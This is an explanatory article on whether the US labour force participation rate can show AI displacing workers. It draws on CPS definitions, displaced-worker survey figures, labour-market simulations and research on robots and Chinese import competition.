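# Can the labour force participation rate show that AI is putting people out of work?

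## What the participation rate counts

The labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population that has a job or is actively looking for one. In the United States, it covers civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives a rate of 61.8% for November 2026. Economists read it alongside the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

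That omission is why participation comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose AI takes over someone's work, and the person looks for a new job for a few months, then gives up. The unemployment rate no longer includes that person, but the participation rate falls. A fall in participation could therefore mean that AI is putting people out of work. It could also come from retirement, longer schooling, a recession or a revised population estimate. When US participation fell in 2026, economists disagreed about the cause.

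### Employed, unemployed and neither

The US figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The survey has run since 1940, according to the BLS, and its sample is now about 60,000 eligible households. Most questions are about a single reference week, generally the one that contains the 12th of the month. Interviewers ask people what they did, never whether they are unemployed. The BLS explains that a computer program then classifies each person as employed, unemployed or not in the labour force.

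The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work during the reference week, for an employer or in their own business, even if the business lost money. People who were away from a job because of holiday, illness, a strike or parental leave also count as employed, as do those who worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business or farm. Volunteering, unpaid internships and housework do not count. A person with three jobs counts once. Because one hour is enough, an illustrator whose commissions shrink from forty hours a week to two still counts as employed.

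To count as unemployed, a person must have had no job in the reference week, been available to take one, and made at least one active effort to find one in the four weeks ending with that week. Sending an application, attending an interview and asking friends for leads are active efforts because each could lead to a job offer without any further step. Reading job advertisements without answering any does not qualify, and neither does taking a training course. The only people exempt from the search requirement are those on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them. Whether someone receives unemployment benefits makes no difference.

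Everyone else is outside the labour force, and economists call them nonparticipants. *The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put their number at 105.0 million in October 2026, of whom only about 6.0 million wanted a job. About 1.6 million were "marginally attached" to the labour force, meaning that they wanted work, could have started, and had searched in the past year but not in the past four weeks. These included 448,000 "discouraged workers", who had not searched mainly because they believed there was no job for them, because none existed, they lacked the training, or employers would think them too old. Discouraged workers are the closest match in the official statistics to the popular picture of someone whom AI has driven out of the job market, but they made up less than half of one per cent of nonparticipants.

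### Three rates and the identity that links them

Write P for the population, E for the number of employed people, U for the number of unemployed people, and L for the labour force, which is E plus U. The three standard rates, each usually shown as a percentage, are:

- participation rate = L ÷ P
- unemployment rate = U ÷ L
- employment–population ratio = E ÷ P

The unemployment rate has a different denominator from the other two, and much confusion starts there. A person who stops searching leaves both the top and the bottom of the unemployment rate, which falls although nobody has found work. The three rates fit together all the same. Since L is the sum of E and U, the employed share of the labour force is 1 − U/L, and multiplying that share by the participation rate gives the employment–population ratio:

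E/P = (L/P) × (1 − U/L)

Any two of the rates therefore determine the third. In October 2026, 105.161 million people of prime age (25 to 54) were employed and 3.898 million were unemployed, giving a labour force of 109.059 million and an unemployment rate of 3.57%. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) put the prime-age employment–population ratio at 80.70% in November, unchanged from October. Dividing 80.70 by 0.9643, the employed share of the labour force, gives a prime-age participation rate of 83.7%. The same figures imply a prime-age population of about 130.3 million, of whom about 21.3 million were neither working nor looking for work.

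Suppose one million of those employed people lost their jobs and nothing else changed. The effect on the published rates would depend on what they did next.

| What the million people do | Participation rate | Unemployment rate | Employment–population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their jobs (October 2026) | 83.7% | 3.6% | 80.7% |
| Lose them and all find others | 83.7% | 3.6% | 80.7% |
| Lose them and all keep searching | 83.7% | 4.5% | 79.9% |
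| Lose them and all stop searching | 82.9% | 3.6% | 79.9% |

The participation rate falls only when people who lose their jobs stop looking for work. The employment–population ratio falls whether or not they keep looking, which is an advantage, but on its own it does not distinguish those who keep looking from those who stop.

The November 2026 figures for the whole population show why analysts need more than one rate. Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but the employment–population ratio did not change, so by the identity participation had to fall, and it did, by a tenth of a point. In *A weakening labor market*, Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that unemployment had come down for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labour force. Berger looked at the same release, saw a slowly improving job market, and warned against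 overreacting to a single report. Gould's arithmetic for the month is right, but a change of a tenth of a point in one month is very little evidence for a broader conclusion.

### Displacement, unemployment, nonparticipation and disemployment

People often use these four words interchangeably. The career of an imaginary 41-year-old claims processor at an insurance company shows how they differ.

The company installs an AI system that reads routine claims, and the processor moves to disputed ones. This is displacement, the loss of a particular job or task to a machine, but the processor is still employed, so no labour force statistic changes. A year later the system handles disputes too, and the company lays the processor off, which displaces the whole job. The processor starts applying elsewhere within days and so counts as unemployed in the CPS. The participation rate still does not change,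 because the labour force includes people looking for work as well as people who have it.

After five months without an offer, the claims processor stops applying and enrols in a bookkeeping course. The job loss lowers the participation rate only when the processor becomes a nonparticipant, four weeks after the last application. The Bureau may still count the processor as marginally attached until a year after that application, if the processor wants a job and is free to start one. It would not count the processor as discouraged, because the reason for not searching is training. After that year, in the statistics, the processor looks much like someone who left work by choice. If the processor then takes a Saturday job at a garden centre for perhaps a fifth of the old salary, the participation rate returns to where it began.

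Disemployment is a net fall in the number of people with jobs, once all new hiring is counted, so it can happen to an economy but not to one person. If a hospital hires a parent returning from several years at home in the same week that the insurer lets the processor go, total employment is unchanged. Displacement can therefore be widespread without any disemployment. A company's announcement that it has replaced 500 staff with software is evidence of displacement, but it doesn't show how many of the 500 will be working a year later.

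### Why analysts prefer ages 25 to 54

The rate for everyone aged 16 and over is a poor guide to job prospects because it depends heavily on how many people are in school or retired. In October 2026 fewer than one in five Americans aged 65 and over was in the labour force. As that group grows, the overall rate falls even if participation at each age stays the same. The Economic Policy Institute reports that the overall rate is now below its 2000 peak largely because the baby-boom generation has retired. Young people have also been staying in education longer. To remove most of both effects, the institute follows the usual practice of concentrating on ages 25 to 54.

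Even in the narrower age range, not everyone ought to be working, because some people in their thirties and forties are raising children, caring for parents, studying or living with a disability that rules out a job. For this reason, the Economic Policy Institute argues that there is no ideal participation rate. A high rate can reflect plentiful jobs, or a safety net so limited that people who are unwell have to work.

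Prime-age figures also leave out more than a third of people with jobs. Of the 163.6 million people employed in October 2026, about 20.2 million were under 25 and 38.3 million were 55 or older. Some of them may be among the first people AI affects. The prime-age rate does not cover a 23-year-old graduate who cannot find a first office job and goes back to university, or a 58-year-old who loses a job to software and retires early. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 was 7.5% in October 2026, about twice the prime-age figure, and a drop in participation in that age group would need its own explanation.

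### The prime-age rate since 1976

The prime-age rate rose from 74.8% in 1976 to a yearly peak of 84.2% in 1997, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Labor force participation among prime-age adults is higher today*. Women accounted for all of that rise. Their rate went from 56.8% to 76.7%, while the rate for men was already in a long decline. The combined rate then fell to 80.8% in 2015, mostly in the six years after the 2008 recession began. It recovered to 82.5% in 2019, dropped to 81.4% in 2020 during the pandemic, and reached 83.6% by 2024.

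Prime-age participation continued to recover as AI tools spread through offices. In January 2026 the monthly rate reached 84.0% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor Force Participation Rate*), its highest level in nearly a quarter of a century, as Scheid (2026) reported in *'Prime-age' Americans in workforce rise to 25-year high*. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that it had slipped to 83.3% by June and was back at 83.7% by September, the same as the October figure calculated above. In late 2026, prime-age participation was about half a point below its best year on record and almost three points above its 2015 low.

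### What a good indicator would do

Economic indicators can be judged by two properties that doctors use to judge diagnostic tests, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the tendency of a test to come out positive when the disease is present, so a sensitive indicator of AI displacement tends to move when AI is displacing people. Specificity is the tendency of a test to stay negative when the disease is absent, so an indicator with high specificity tends to stay still when AI is not displacing anyone.

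The participation rate may be neither sensitive nor specific enough to show that AI is putting people out of work. It did not move when the claims processor lost a set of tasks and then a job, and it would never have moved if the processor had found other work at once. It can also fall for reasons other than generative AI. The largest sustained fall in the prime-age series, 3.4 points between 1997 and 2015, ended before generative AI was on the market. The high of January 2026 does not prove that AI had put nobody out of work by then, because other factors could have drawn more people into work than AI pushed out.

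The two properties together determine how far a fall in the rate should change anyone's mind. The strength of the evidence is the chance of seeing such a fall if AI is displacing many workers, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI is not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a half-point fall within a year would occur in six years out of ten with heavy AI displacement and in three years out of ten without it. The ratio is two, so the fall doubles the odds. An economist who had thought heavy displacement had a one-in-five chance, or odds of one to four, should move to odds of one to two, or a one-in-three chance, which is a real change of opinion but far from establishing that heavy displacement is happening. If half-point falls were just as common without heavy displacement as with it, the ratio would be one and the economist's opinion should not change.

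Whether a fall in participation can show that AI is putting people out of work therefore depends on how far a given amount of displacement would lower the rate and how often other causes lower it by as much.

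## How a job lost to AI reaches the participation rate

When an AI system takes over a task, the participation rate falls only if an employer cuts a job or leaves one unfilled, and the person who would have held that job fails to find another and then stops looking. Some people keep their jobs, some find new ones and some keep looking, so the rate falls by much less than the number of lost jobs would suggest. Surveys give rough estimates for most of these steps.

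### From saved time to lost jobs

No agency counts the tasks that AI has taken over, but researchers have asked workers how much they use it. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) draws on surveys of employed Americans aged 18 to 64. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, these workers spent 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. In an average private-sector week of 34.4 hours, that saving amounts to between half an hour and 45 minutes.

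Saving a worker half an hour a week doesn't eliminate that worker's job. The employer may get more work out of the same staff, or the staff may go home earlier. To cut a job, a firm has to pool the time saved across workers, and at these rates it takes between 45 and 71 workers to free up one full post. Meng and Chen use as a benchmark the extreme case in which employers turn every saved hour into lower employment. Their re-estimates of two employment comparisons are too imprecise to rule out even that case.

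The true figure could be higher than the benchmark, though, because the surveys cover only people who have jobs. If a bank replaces a call centre with a voice system, the former agents are no longer there to report any time saved.

### Layoffs and vacancies that never open

An employer that needs fewer people can lay some off or stop replacing those who leave. A survey can find and question people who were laid off. When an employer doesn't replace someone who leaves, another person searches for work for longer as a result, but there is no job loser for a survey to find.

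Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated both routes. In the simulation, 300 people and a supply of AI "workers" compete for jobs at 25 firms. People come across openings slowly, while each AI worker without a job applies to five firms every period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they dismiss a person when the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing. With AI at 70% of the human wage, 12.2 fewer people had jobs than in matching runs without AI. When Fofanah raised the cost of firing until no firm dismissed anyone, employment still fell by 5.0 because firms hired fewer people. Layoffs account for the other 7.2 jobs.

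When AI cost exactly as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet employment fell by 27.7. Cheap AI had led firms to expand, which created jobs for people too. At the higher price, firms had less reason to grow, and AI still filled many of the remaining openings. The effect also depended heavily on how much more customers would buy as prices fell, and it nearly vanished when demand was very responsive to price.

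The parameters are stylised and wages never adjust, so these numbers are not estimates for a real economy. Nobody in the simulation gives up looking for work, so 12.2 fewer jobs among 300 people raise unemployment by the full 4.1 percentage points. The simulation does show how employment could fall a long way without any layoffs. Many real jobseekers depend on new openings. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the unemployed in October 2026 included 3.2 million people who had lost jobs or finished temporary ones, but also 2.3 million who were returning to the labour force and 0.8 million who were entering it for the first time.

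### What displaced workers do next

The best evidence on what follows a layoff is the Displaced Worker Survey, a set of extra questions asked in the CPS every second January. It covers employees aged 20 and over who lost a job in the previous three calendar years because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) puts the total at 7.4 million for 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million for 2021 to 2023. The bureau's *Total displaced workers by selected characteristics and employment status in January 2026* gives their employment status when they were interviewed.

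| Age | Displaced, 2023–25 | Employed | Unemployed | Out of the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 | 0.6 million | 73.2% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| 25 to 54 | 5.1 million | 71.1% | 19.5% | 9.4% |
| 55 to 64 | 1.3 million | 61.0% | 22.4% | 16.6% |
| 65 and over | 0.5 million | 39.8% | 13.6% | 46.6% |

Of every ten prime-age workers who lost a job, about seven had another, two were looking for work and one had left the labour force. The share who had left was similar 18 years earlier, at 11.0% (*Total displaced workers by selected characteristics and employment status in January 2008*).

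Even 9.4% may overstate the share who left the labour force because they lost their jobs. About 16% of prime-age Americans are outside the labour force at any time, and some of the displaced workers would have left anyway to raise children or study. But the figure could also be too low, because someone who lost a job in December 2025 had had only a few weeks to look for another when surveyed, and may have given up since.

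The survey has no question about AI. An AI layoff would often be counted as "position or shift abolished". Among people who had held their job for at least three years, that category grew from 37.5% of job losses in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) to 44.4% in the 2026 edition. The category also includes ordinary reorganisations, so the increase is at most weak evidence of AI layoffs.

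Occupation is a little more informative. Among people who lost office and administrative support jobs, which AI is likely to affect, 27.8% were unemployed and only 6.4% had left the labour force. Among those who lost factory production jobs, 19.6% had left. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by industry and class of worker of lost job* shows a similar pattern for finance and for professional and technical services, where about 31% were unemployed and fewer than 10% had left the labour force. If AI displaces mainly office workers, and they behave like these, unemployment would rise well before participation fell. These groups are small, however, and in the January 2024 survey 20.1% of the long-tenured workers displaced from professional and technical services had left the labour force, about twice the 2026 share.

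Monthly data from the CPS show much more movement. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Labor Force Flows Unemployed to Not in Labor Force* (2026) shows that 1.75 million unemployed people, roughly a quarter of the total, left the labour force in April 2026. Almost as many of the unemployed leave the labour force as find work. In February 2026, before seasonal adjustment, 1.65 million left, according to FRED, and 1.70 million found jobs, according to YCharts' *US Labor Force Flows Unemployed to Employed* (2026).

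A quarter of unemployed people leave the labour force each month, yet only one in ten displaced workers are outside it up to three years after losing their job. The figures differ because the unemployed include students, parents returning to work and others who had not lost a job, and because many people who stop searching start again soon afterwards. Most of these exits are offset by people entering the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November 2026. That is about a tenth of the number who typically leave it from unemployment alone each month. The Displaced Worker Survey is the better guide to AI's effect because it follows up people who are known to have lost a job.

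### Why the fall comes late

A worker who loses a job to AI may not affect the participation rate for most of a year. Some know in advance: about 45% of long-tenured displaced workers received written notice, and they are still employed while the notice runs. Severance pay then lets people afford a longer search, and in some states it postpones the start of unemployment benefits. (It can also work the other way. Someone who lives on severance and takes the summer off from job-hunting is outside the labour force within weeks.)

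Unemployment benefits cause a more systematic delay, because claimants generally have to look for work, which keeps them in the labour force. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) uses estimates by the economist Robert Valletta for people eligible for benefits who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. In an average month, 7.8% of them found work and 9.3% left the labour force. Ten more weeks of benefits lowered the monthly chance of leaving by about half a percentage point. Related research found that extended benefits had little effect on how quickly people found jobs, so the extra weeks mostly kept people searching who would otherwise have stopped.

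Long job searches are common even in a fairly healthy job market. In October 2026, about 2.0 million people, or 27.6% of the unemployed, had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. If someone loses a job in January, draws benefits for 26 weeks and sends a last application when the benefits end in July, the participation rate falls in August at the earliest. Each monthly figure therefore partly reflects layoffs from several months earlier, and a wave of AI layoffs in late 2026 would have had little effect on the rate by the end of the year.

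### Losses that the prime-age rate misses

Some of the harm never appears in the prime-age rate. If we apply the shares in the table above to the numbers displaced, about 980,000 people who lost a job in 2023–25 were outside the labour force in January 2026. Only about 480,000 of them were of prime age. Some 425,000 were 55 or older, and for many of them leaving the labour force would have meant retiring earlier than planned.

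Among people under 25, the main loss may be jobs they never get. Those who have never had a job cannot appear in the Displaced Worker Survey, which counts people who have lost one. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the employment gap for young workers at 19% in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. If they are still struggling at 25, they begin to count in the prime-age rate, but only several years after the first job they missed.

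Cutting workers' hours does not change the participation rate, whatever their age. If employers used all the reported time savings to shorten every worker's week by 30 to 45 minutes, total hours would fall by as much as in Meng and Chen's benchmark, but participation would stay the same. The average private-sector workweek instead rose from 34.2 hours in October 2025 to 34.4 a year later. But 4.8 million people were working part-time in October 2026 because they could not get full-time hours, 339,000 more than in September, and all of them count as employed.

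The participation rate also does not show whether people who lose a job end up in a worse one, because it includes everyone in work, whatever they earn. Among long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and had found another by January 2026, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. The survey does not show how much of this decline, if any, is due to AI.

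### How large a fall to expect

A rough estimate assumes that employers turn all the reported time savings into job losses, and that a quarter of the people who lose work leave the labour force. About 81% of prime-age people are employed, so savings of 1.4 to 2.2% of hours would put 1.1 to 1.8% of the prime-age population out of work. The participation rate would then fall by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, as between 370,000 and 580,000 people left the labour force.

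Neither assumption is a finding. The first is Meng and Chen's extreme case, and the true share of saved time that ends in job cuts could be close to zero. The second depends on what "lose work" means. If it includes everyone whose job disappears, even those who soon find another, the Displaced Worker Survey suggests that 9.4% leave the labour force. If it means a net fall in employment, people who found new jobs are excluded and the share is about a third, because 28.9% of prime-age displaced workers had no job in January 2026, including the 9.4% who had left the labour force.

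The table shows how many percentage points the prime-age participation rate falls under different versions of both assumptions. In each range, the first figure is for time savings of 1.4% and the second is for savings of 2.2%.

| Share of saved time that becomes job losses | 9.4% leave the labour force | 25% leave | 33% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.03–0.04 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Half | 0.05–0.08 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.18–0.29 |
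| All | 0.11–0.17 | 0.28–0.44 | 0.37–0.58 |

Even the largest figure is smaller than the 0.7-point fall between January and June 2026, more than half of which had reversed by September. The effect would also have built up gradually. A fall of 0.3 to 0.4 points over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to mid-2026 is about a tenth of a point a year.

For job losses alone to lower the prime-age participation rate by half a point in a year, about 650,000 people would have to leave the labour force. If 9.4% of displaced workers leave, 6.9 million prime-age workers would have to be displaced in that year. Only 5.1 million lost jobs for any reason in the three years from 2023 to 2025. AI layoffs alone therefore couldn't plausibly explain a sudden half-point fall, unless displaced workers have begun to leave the labour force far more often than they used to.

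Other rates would change more in response to the same losses. If all the saved time became a net loss of jobs, and a quarter of the people who lost them left the labour force while the rest looked for work, prime-age unemployment would rise from 3.6% to between 4.6% and 5.2%. It was still 3.6% in October 2026, which is evidence against a net loss on that scale, although strong hiring elsewhere could have hidden part of it.

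### If adoption speeds up

The calculation treats the share of people who give up as fixed. Levy Yeyati's model suggests that it could rise steeply if AI spread faster. In the model AI eventually takes over 35% of all labour tasks, and only the speed varies. Displaced workers must retrain before they can work again, and the retraining system can handle a limited number each year. When the queue is short, a worker needs about nine and a half months on average. The number completing in a year is

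M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the most the system can handle. Levy Yeyati's reference case sets Z at 2.6% of the workforce per year. With 2% of the workforce in the queue, the formula implies an average wait of about 15 months. With 10% in the queue, the wait is nearly four years. From time to time each worker gets a chance to leave for good, which for a prime-age worker might mean disability insurance, and takes it if it is worth more than staying in the queue. A crowded queue makes staying less attractive, as do the lower wages that result when many retrained workers arrive in the same occupations at once.

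Levy Yeyati simulated AI adoption at two speeds. In the simulation, 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good when adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and 26.0% do when it takes 4.4 years. Halving retraining capacity raises the shares to 24.4% and 45.3%.

Levy Yeyati took the 8.0% from the January 2024 Displaced Worker Survey as an input to the simulation, using a narrower definition of leaving the labour force than the table above. The 26.0% is the simulation's result, and it depends on a retraining capacity that nobody has measured. It is also an average over all ages. The prime-age share would probably be lower, because workers aged 55 to 67 left at almost three times the rate of those aged 35 to 54 in the 2024 data.

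Displacement in the model is far higher than in current data. Even on the slow path, AI displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year at its peak, compared with about 1.5% a year for all causes in 2023–25. Over the whole transition, people equal to about 2.5% of the workforce leave it permanently on the slow path, and about 8% on the fast one. A loss of that size would be hard to miss in the participation rate. But even if all the time savings that workers have reported so far had turned into job losses, the effect could still be too small to distinguish from the rate's ordinary movements.

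## What robots and import competition did to participation

Industrial robots and Chinese imports both eliminated many American factory jobs after 1990, and economists have studied the effects long enough to show that participation responds to displacement. Participation fell in the places that lost the most jobs, and most of the additional people without jobs there were not looking for one. The effect on the national rate was much smaller and is still disputed.

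### Comparing places instead of years

National figures make it hard to isolate the effect of one shock, because there is only one national participation rate each year, and trade, technology and the age of the population are all changing at once. Economists therefore compare local labour markets, usually commuting zones, which are clusters of counties within which many people travel to work. The US mainland has 722 of them.

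The method works because industries cluster geographically. Robots went mainly into a few industries, so zones that specialised in those industries were far more exposed. If employment fell more in the exposed zones than elsewhere after the robots arrived, but not before, robots are a likely cause.

### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, applied this method to programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. They calculated each zone's exposure by adding up, across 19 industries:

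(industry's share of the zone's workers) × (rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose a fifth of a zone's workers make cars, car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry adds any. The zone's exposure is 0.2 × 20, or four robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtracted the robots an industry would have added because its output grew.

American robot purchases alone could mislead, because a car maker might automate because its union had won higher wages, or put off buying robots because of a local recession, and either event could affect employment directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each zone's exposure from its industry mix in 1970 and from robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States. A slump in Detroit does not change how many robots Swedish factories buy,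 so the prediction should reflect advances in the technology. This predictor, which economists call an instrument, fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents, so the study also controls for Chinese imports and for the share of routine jobs, many of which disappear in recessions.

Between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment–population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The fall in employment was equivalent to about six jobs per robot. Just over a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in industries such as construction, retail and personal services, which sold less because factory workers had less to spend.

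The national estimate is lower, at 0.2 points or about 400,000 jobs, because some of the gains from robots go to other zones. Goods become cheaper everywhere, and the profits go to owners who may live far from the factory. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated those gains with a model of trade between zones, which assumes, among other things, that robots cut costs by 30%. They advise more caution about the national figure than the local one.

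About three-quarters of the additional people without work had left the labour force, and the rest were unemployed. If the national loss split the same way, robots lowered the participation rate by about 0.15 points over 14 years.

The main doubt about these estimates concerns the car industry. Its share of local employment explains 67% of the variation in exposure between zones, so the study largely compares car-making areas with everywhere else. Anything else that hurt those areas could be mistaken for an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo replied by separately estimating the effects of robots in car making and in other industries. The results were similar, although the estimate for other industries is less precise. They also found that the more exposed zones had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and that output grew in the industries that installed the most robots, which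 suggests those industries were not simply in decline.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local employment effect was about 40% smaller, possibly because wages had continued to fall and some jobs had come back. The Century Foundation, a think tank, estimated a far larger fall of 3.5 points per robot for young, less-educated workers in Midwestern manufacturing. It also found that robots may benefit some workers without a degree when economic conditions are right.

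### Imports from China

The growth in US imports from China was a larger shock. They rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007 (in 2007 dollars). In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the increase in each industry's imports among commuting zones according to their shares of national employment in that industry. A zone that made furniture or toys was therefore more exposed than one that made aircraft. They used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, as their instrument, because these should reflect China's growing strength as a producer more than changes in American demand.

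The table shows the changes among people aged 16 to 64 for every $1,000-per-worker increase in a zone's exposure over a decade. All figures are percentage points of the population.

| Education | Fall in employment | Rise in unemployment | Rise in nonparticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| At least some college | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| No college | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

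As with robots, nonparticipation accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fall in employment. People without a college education lost far more work than those with one, but nonparticipation's share of the loss was about the same in both groups. The share differed more by age, at 68% for people aged 16 to 34, 71% for those aged 35 to 49, and 84% for those aged 50 to 64. Some of those who left the labour force went on to disability benefits.

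In the Displaced Worker Survey, by contrast, only about a third of the prime-age people still without a job had left the labour force. The survey covers people who lost a job in roughly the past three years, while the local studies measure changes over seven years or more, by which time many jobseekers have given up. The local figures also include people who never lost a job, such as school leavers who could not find a first job.

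If employers turned all the reported time savings from AI into job losses, and three-quarters of the people left without work eventually left the labour force, prime-age participation would fall by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, rather than the earlier estimate of at most 0.6. But a fall of that size would take years.

### How long the effect lasted

*The China Syndrome* found no clear sign that people moved away from places that lost their factories or found work in other industries, though economists had expected them to do one or the other. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) then followed local labour markets to 2019 in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*. The rapid growth in China's share of the US market had ended around 2010, so they could look for a recovery over most of a decade.

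Employment in the exposed zones was still depressed in 2019. Over the whole period, import competition lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55% of the actual decline. About 86% of that loss carried through to overall employment, so jobs in other industries made up for very little of it. The only groups that left exposed zones in measurable numbers were immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. The damage was worse in zones with fewer college-educated workers and in those that depended on a narrow range of industries.

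Employment rates in coal regions were also still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. Displacement can therefore lower participation for decades in the places it hits hardest.

### Accounting for the national fall

The share of Americans aged 16 and over with a job fell from 64.3% in 1999 to 60.4% in 2018. In *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, Abraham and Kearney (2020) tried to work out how much each cause contributed to that fall. They studied employment rather than participation, but they note that the two have generally moved together over long periods.

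If employment rates at each age had stayed the same, changes in the age and sex of the population would have lowered the ratio by 3.8 points, equal to the whole observed fall. Falling employment among people under 55 lowered it by another 2.7 points, about 1.1 of them from the prime ages, while rising employment among people aged 55 and over raised it by 1.6 points. The population's shift towards these older age groups as they were working more raised it by the remaining 1.0 point.

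To explain the falls within age groups, Abraham and Kearney took the most credible estimate of each cause's effect and multiplied it by how much that cause had changed. They ranked Chinese imports and robots as the most important of the causes they could measure. Greater use of disability insurance mattered less. Higher state minimum wages and the growing number of people with prison records contributed modestly.

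An earlier version of the work covered 1999 to 2016, when the ratio fell by 4.5 points. Abraham and Kearney attributed 1.04 points of that fall, or about 2.65 million workers, to Chinese imports in a summary for VoxEU. The Maryland Population Research Center's *Abraham and Kearney examine employment-decline rates* attributes 0.37 points to robots. Together the two shocks account for just under a third of the fall.

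There was too little evidence to measure the effects of some possible causes: difficulty in arranging child care, better video games and other home entertainment, changing social norms, opioid use, the spread of occupational licensing, and the decline in how often people change jobs. Even the causes that were measured overlap. Abraham and Kearney note that without disability benefits, fewer workers displaced by trade would probably have left the labour force, so a worker's exit after losing a job to imports may be due partly to trade and partly to the benefits.

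### From local losses to a national total

The effects of robots and Chinese imports were easy to see when comparing places but hard to see over time. The table compares these effects, assuming that lost employment was split between unemployment and nonparticipation in the same proportions nationally as locally. The zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles are a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking by exposure.

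| Comparison | Fall in employment–population ratio | Fall in participation rate | Fall in participation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots: 75th against 25th percentile zone, 1990–2007 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.02 points |
| Robots: national, 1990–2007 | 0.2 points | 0.15 points | 0.01 points |
| Imports: 75th against 25th percentile zone, 2000–07 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | 0.08 points |
| Imports: national, 1999–2016 | 1.04 points | 0.7 points | 0.04 points |

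The gaps between the most and least exposed places were far wider. Detroit's exposure to robots exceeded that of West Palm Beach, Florida, by about nine robots per thousand workers. At 0.39 points for each additional robot per thousand workers, that implies a difference of about 3.5 points in employment. The implied difference in participation is about 2.6 points.

Chinese imports may have lowered the national participation rate by 0.7 percentage points over 17 years. The prime-age rate fell by as much in the first half of 2026. The national rate can also recover while local damage lasts. Prime-age participation recovered between 2015 and 2019, while employment in the areas most exposed to imports was still depressed.

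Even these national figures are uncertain, because comparing places shows only relative losses. Suppose the employment–population ratio falls by two points more in a zone with many robots than in a zone with none. The ratio might have fallen three points in the first zone and one point in the second, or it might have fallen one point in the first and risen one point in the second. The comparison gives the same result in both cases, although the national effects are very different.

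The usual defence is to treat each zone as a small economy that barely affects the others. In the conference draft of *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson acknowledge that trade and migration can carry a shock from one zone to another, and look for evidence that this happened. In 2013 they had also argued that export gains could not have cancelled the losses, because the United States bought $330 billion of goods from China in 2007 and sold it only $57 billion. In *The China shock* (2016), they reported that offsetting job gains in other industries had yet to appear nationally.

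*You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, disputes this. It argues that Chinese imports may have reduced manufacturing employment much less than commonly believed, or even increased it. The 2013 study's estimate also depends on which import growth is counted. Chinese imports explain 44% of the decline in the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007 if all the growth in those imports had the estimated effect, but 21% if only the part driven by China's own growth counts.

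The local losses from robots and import competition are well established, but the national total is much less certain. The national participation rate could likewise stay flat even if AI caused serious displacement in some places, and a small fall would be very hard to attribute to AI.

### Why AI is harder to study this way

Robots mainly replaced manual factory workers, whereas research reviewed in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) finds that exposure to AI is greatest in highly educated, highly paid white-collar occupations. Such workers may find new jobs more easily than factory workers did. But the import study gives little reason to assume that those who don't will keep looking. Even among people who had been to college, nonparticipation accounted for nearly three-quarters of lost employment.

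AI's effect on employment may also differ in direction from that of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that investment in information technology, unlike investment in robots, did not reduce employment or wages. If AI mostly helps office workers do their jobs, as a lot of earlier software did, the robot estimates are the wrong guide to its effect.

AI could also act faster. China's exports took almost two decades to reach their peak effect on the US market. According to Levy Yeyati, generative AI has already spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. The same total job loss would be easier to see in the national participation rate if it happened within three or four years.

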